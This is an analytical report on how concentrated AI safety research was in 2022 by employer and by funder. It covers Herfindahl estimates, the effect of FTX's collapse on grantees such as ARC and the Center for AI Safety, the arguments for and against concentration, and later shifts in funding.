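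The three companies' share of researchers depends more on the uncertainty in McAleese's estimates than on which table is used. If everyone else stayed at the central estimate, the companies would have 6% of the researchers at the bottom of his ranges and 40% at the top.

Counting by employer also hides links between groups. Sam Bowman, whose New York University laboratory has its own row, was spending the 2022–23 academic year at Anthropic. The Future of Humanity Institute ran its causal group jointly with DeepMind. According to Larks, most of OpenAI's safety team left in December 2020, most of them to start Anthropic and Paul Christiano to start the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Some of the field's separate organisations were therefore run by former OpenAI colleagues.

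### The funders' shares

Of the $117 million that the four main funds gave in 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $73 million, or 62%. The FTX Future Fund gave another 27%, so two donors supplied 90% of the total. Excluding FTX, which failed that November, Open Philanthropy's share was 86%.

These figures cover only grants for AI safety from four funds. The next table shows how Open Philanthropy's share changes with a different total.

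| What the total includes | Total, millions of dollars | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Four main funds | 117 | 62% |
| The same, without FTX | 85 | 86% |
| Four funds, plus a quarter of Open Philanthropy's grants for growing effective altruism | 135 | 67% |
| All donors and the inferred cost of company safety teams | 152 | 48% |
| The same, counting all of Anthropic's staff as safety staff | 235 | 31% |

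The answer for the whole field is therefore about half, unless one counts everything Anthropic did as safety work. The first two rows are more relevant to anyone who needed a grant, because a university researcher could not apply for the money DeepMind spent on salaries.

FTX's fund gave its $32 million in roughly six months. At that pace, it would have given about $64 million in a full year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy, and the field would have had two large donors.

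The year before, Open Philanthropy gave 80% of the $86 million that Larks counted. Its share falls to 56% if its $47 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology is left out.

### Many employers, few payers

The Herfindahl index measures concentration among employers and among funders on the same scale. It is the sum of the squares of each group's share. If four groups each have a quarter of the field, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dividing one by the index gives four. When the groups are unequal, the same division gives the number of equal-sized groups that would be just as concentrated.

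For McAleese's technical researchers, the index is about 0.036, equivalent to 28 equal groups, if each of the 80 people in "Other" counts as a group of one. Leaving those people out gives 15 equal groups, and counting them as a single organisation gives eight or nine. For the four funders, the index is (73² + 32² + 7² + 5²)/117², or 0.47, equivalent to about two equal funders. Without FTX, it rises to 0.75, equivalent to 1.3 equal funders.

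The 28 groups were less independent than their number suggests, because many of them received money from the same donor. The next table sorts McAleese's 277 researchers by who funded their group, using the grants that he and Larks named. Any group that had received a grant from Open Philanthropy is counted under it, even if the group also had other donors.

| Payer | Groups | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
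| Three large AI companies | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic | 55 |
| Other companies | Conjecture, GoodAI, Aligned AI, Encultured AI | 26 |
| Open Philanthropy | CHAI, Redwood Research, MIRI, Center for AI Safety, Jacob Steinhardt's group, ARC | 67 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | David Krueger's group, the Prague group | 9 |
| Unclear | Future of Humanity Institute, Fund for Alignment Research, Sam Bowman's group, the MIT group, Apart Research, the Carnegie Mellon group | 40 |
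| Unclear | "Other" | 80 |

It is unclear who funded 120 people, and the index depends heavily on them. The results below are for the case where each company paid for its own staff.

| Share of the 120 whom Open Philanthropy paid | Index | Equivalent number of equal payers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 12 |
| Half | 0.23 | 4 |
| All | 0.47 | 2 |

The first row is very unlikely, since Open Philanthropy funded SERI MATS, whose fellows are counted under "Other", and probably some of the academic groups. The last row is also unlikely, since universities supported some students and the Long-Term Future Fund supported many independents. About four equal payers seems a fair guess, but the grant records aren't enough to determine the number.

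An organization can also receive a grant without depending on it. MIRI had taken money from Open Philanthropy, but the cryptocurrency gifts it received in 2021 could fund it for more than two years. Treating MIRI as its own payer would raise the 12 in the first row to 15. ARC's awards for 2022 included about $2.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.25 million each from Open Philanthropy and FTX, so no donor gave as much as half of the total. Redwood, by contrast, had $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Open Philanthropy provided 89% of the two awards combined.

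### Worries before the collapse

Larks had argued in December 2021 that Open Philanthropy's dominance in effective altruism made it hard to evaluate independently. He thought well of its grantmakers, but almost everyone who could judge its grants had either received its money or might want to.

The smaller funds had the same problem to a lesser degree, because they relied on people from the organisations that needed money. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers included Adam Gleave, later a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, and Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI. Larks told readers to assume he could have a conflict of interest over any organisation in his review. The field had only a few hundred people, so anyone who understood the research well enough to judge it probably knew the applicants.

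Funders were also linked to OpenAI through its board. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, joined the board after the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, and left in 2021, the year the grant ended. Helen Toner, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had recently stopped managing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, joined the board, also in 2021.

FTX's fund had its own source of money, but its thinking was close to Open Philanthropy's, so it may not have made the field much less dependent on one set of opinions. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously made grants in this area at Open Philanthropy. Asked what the new fund would add, its staff answered that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that the two had very similar worldviews. They hoped to find different projects through an open call for proposals and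 through regranting, which meant giving other people budgets to award.

Larsen found the work of DeepMind's alignment team promising, but he disapproved of DeepMind as a whole because he thought a company so close to building human-level AI encouraged others to race. He thought OpenAI mainly made AI more capable, which left less time to solve alignment. Larks was pleased that so much of the best research was happening inside companies, though it left small donors with less to do.

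### What FTX's failure did to alignment groups

Four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) described FTX's founder as a major donor to AI safety. Some grantees had never received money they had been counting on, others wondered whether to return money they had received, and all of them now had to look for another donor when there were fewer donors left.

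ARC is the clearest case of a group that gave up its FTX money. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that its $1.25 million grant morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside. It called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants. In 2024 it reported that it had returned the money, less legal and administrative costs.

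Open Philanthropy awarded ARC $1.25 million in November 2022, the same amount ARC was setting aside. It is unclear from the grant record whether the award was meant to replace that money, but it left ARC no worse off.

The Center for AI Safety faced uncertainty over its $6.5 million for longer. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023, almost a year after the bankruptcy, FTX's new managers asked a court for a subpoena to make the centre hand over information about the payments and any contracts. An organisation in that position may be unable to plan around money it already has.

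Other awards for AI safety included $5 million to Ought, $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's research at Cornell and $250,000 to AI Impacts for a survey. These are amounts awarded rather than paid, so they are upper limits on what each recipient could have lost. ARC and the Center for AI Safety together had 12 of the 277 technical researchers in McAleese's estimate, and Ought had about ten employees. Even if all three had closed, the field would have lost less than a tenth of its technical staff.

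Individuals probably had a harder time, since they had no reserves. Nonlinear, a non-profit that helped start AI safety projects, offered emergency grants of under $10,000 to people who had been counting on the Future Fund. Its money came from its own staff and private donors. When it stopped taking applications, it referred people to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders.

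Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had never received their FTX money and from people who wanted to return it. The call covered AI risk, biosecurity and growing the community working on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and recorded its support for organisations separately. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $23,000. At that amount per person, the money would have paid for about 33 people across all three areas.

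At the same time, Open Philanthropy became more selective. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (November 2022), it said it had no money in FTX but would now have many more projects to choose from and would have to reject more of them. Its resources had also shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. It paused most new commitments in its three long-term areas, including AI, for about a month while it worked out how far to raise its standards. It kept its existing commitments, continued to make some urgent grants and still expected to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades.

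Readers disagreed about whether raising the standard was right. One thought Open Philanthropy should spend considerably more over the next year. Another replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project was worth funding, and suggested giving people three months of pay to wind down weaker projects. A third pointed out that only the money had changed, not the researchers or their ideas, so an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. He suggested asking FTX's former grantmakers which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. This was practical, but it would have made the projects that survived even more dependent on a small circle of people who thought alike.

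### The investment in Anthropic

By far the largest sum from FTX went to the company Anthropic. It received $500 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, compared with $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. Counting the whole investment as safety funding would raise the 2022 total to $617 million and FTX's share to 86%, and reduce Open Philanthropy's share to 12%.

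Counting the whole investment in Anthropic as one year's safety spending would be misleading, because the money was for more than safety and for more than one year. But it was about a third of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had raised by the middle of 2023, so one donor's fortune had helped fund both the company with perhaps the largest safety team and many of the small groups outside it.

When FTX went bankrupt, grantees waiting for their next instalment lost that money, but Anthropic had already received its investment. FTX's creditors had a claim to the valuable Anthropic shares, which they could sell. Company funding was less exposed to this failure, although a company can still cut its safety team when its commercial plans change.

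### The case for concentration

Experienced researchers were scarce, and newcomers learn more by working near one. In the summer of 2022, SERI MATS had about six mentors for its 31 fellows, or roughly five fellows per mentor. Spreading those mentors across more organisations would not have increased their number, and might have left fellows in small groups with no one to learn from.

Access to large models was a second reason the field was concentrated. Conjecture trained its own models partly so that it could study systems larger than any available to the public. Most non-profits and university groups could not afford to do this, while the biggest AI companies already had such models. If dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems, the people best placed to study it early are those who work for the companies that build them.

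Shared judgement can also stop bad projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism once had to approve every grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Larks knew of only one veto, of a grant that people widely agreed was bad, and he regretted that the check had become a formality.

Whether more funders are better depends on whether the main danger is missed opportunities or harmful projects. Suppose that a funder wrongly rejects a good project 30% of the time and wrongly accepts a harmful one 5% of the time, and that applicants need only one yes. With three funders who judge independently, the chance that a good project is rejected by all of them falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%, but the chance that a harmful project is funded rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

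### The case against it

How differently funders think matters more than how many there are. If one funder would reject 30% of good projects, three funders who always agree would reject the same 30%. Open Philanthropy and FTX had similar worldviews and partly the same background, so together they gave less protection against errors of judgement than two independent funders would have.

Concentration is also a weakness in research, because one mistaken assumption can waste much of the field's effort if most researchers work on the two or three approaches that large organisations favour. Conjecture set up its Refine programme to find what it called decorrelated research bets, ideas whose success didn't depend on the same assumptions. Larsen and Lifland both liked the programme, Larsen because he thought no existing approach was very promising.

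Conflicts of interest are harder to measure. A company that employs safety researchers also profits from releasing its models, and a researcher who depends on one foundation has a reason not to criticise it. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a company or foundation had suppressed anything, which worried Larks. These incentives don't show that any particular one did.

The best-supported objection to this concentration is that it made the field's funding fragile. Four funds gave money in 2022, and when FTX's failed, more than a quarter of the money went with it. The funders' losses were also linked. The fall in technology shares reduced what Open Philanthropy could give just as FTX's grantees came to it for help. Losing Open Philanthropy would have removed 62% of the money, and the other three funds could not have replaced it.

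Reserves offer some protection against a loss of funding. Larks calculated that MIRI had enough for about five years and AI Impacts for about half a year, so the same loss would have affected them very differently. But he was wary of large reserves because an organisation that doesn't need donors can ignore them. He gave less weight to appeals from groups that wanted much more than 18 months of funding in reserve. Having several donors with different views avoids this trade-off better than having one donor and a large reserve.

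On balance, the case for concentrating researchers was stronger than the case for concentrating donors. Mentors and large models are hard to share at a distance, but a grantee gains little from having only one place to apply. Concentrated funding does help to check harmful projects, but separate funders could keep much of that benefit by consulting one another about the few proposals that seem dangerous.

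### Whether the dependence has lessened

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money came mainly from Jaan Tallinn, gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, almost twice what it had given in all of 2022. Tallinn was also the main donor to a new fund, Lightspeed Grants, which planned to give $5 million in its first round. Together, the $13 million and the $5 million came to a little over half of what FTX had given. The US National Science Foundation's programme added $10 million a year, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

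McAleese's 2025 recount suggests that the large companies' share of researchers has fallen from 28% in 2022 to 15%. He counted 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, out of 604 researchers. The 2022 share would be 20% with independents included, but the recount has no row for them. Readers thought his company figures were too low. If those companies had twice as many safety staff, their share would be 26%, close to the 2022 figure.

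Governments have also become employers. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff in the recount, about 8% of the total and more than any single group in the 2022 table. Its researchers depend on continued support from ministers rather than on philanthropic funding.

The companies on McAleese's list and the AI Security Institute clearly had sources of money other than Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), but many of the non-profits and university groups founded since 2022 could still share one main donor. The field now has more kinds of employer than it had when FTX failed. McAleese's list covers staff rather than grant totals, so it doesn't show whether the field has more than the equivalent of one or two large donors.
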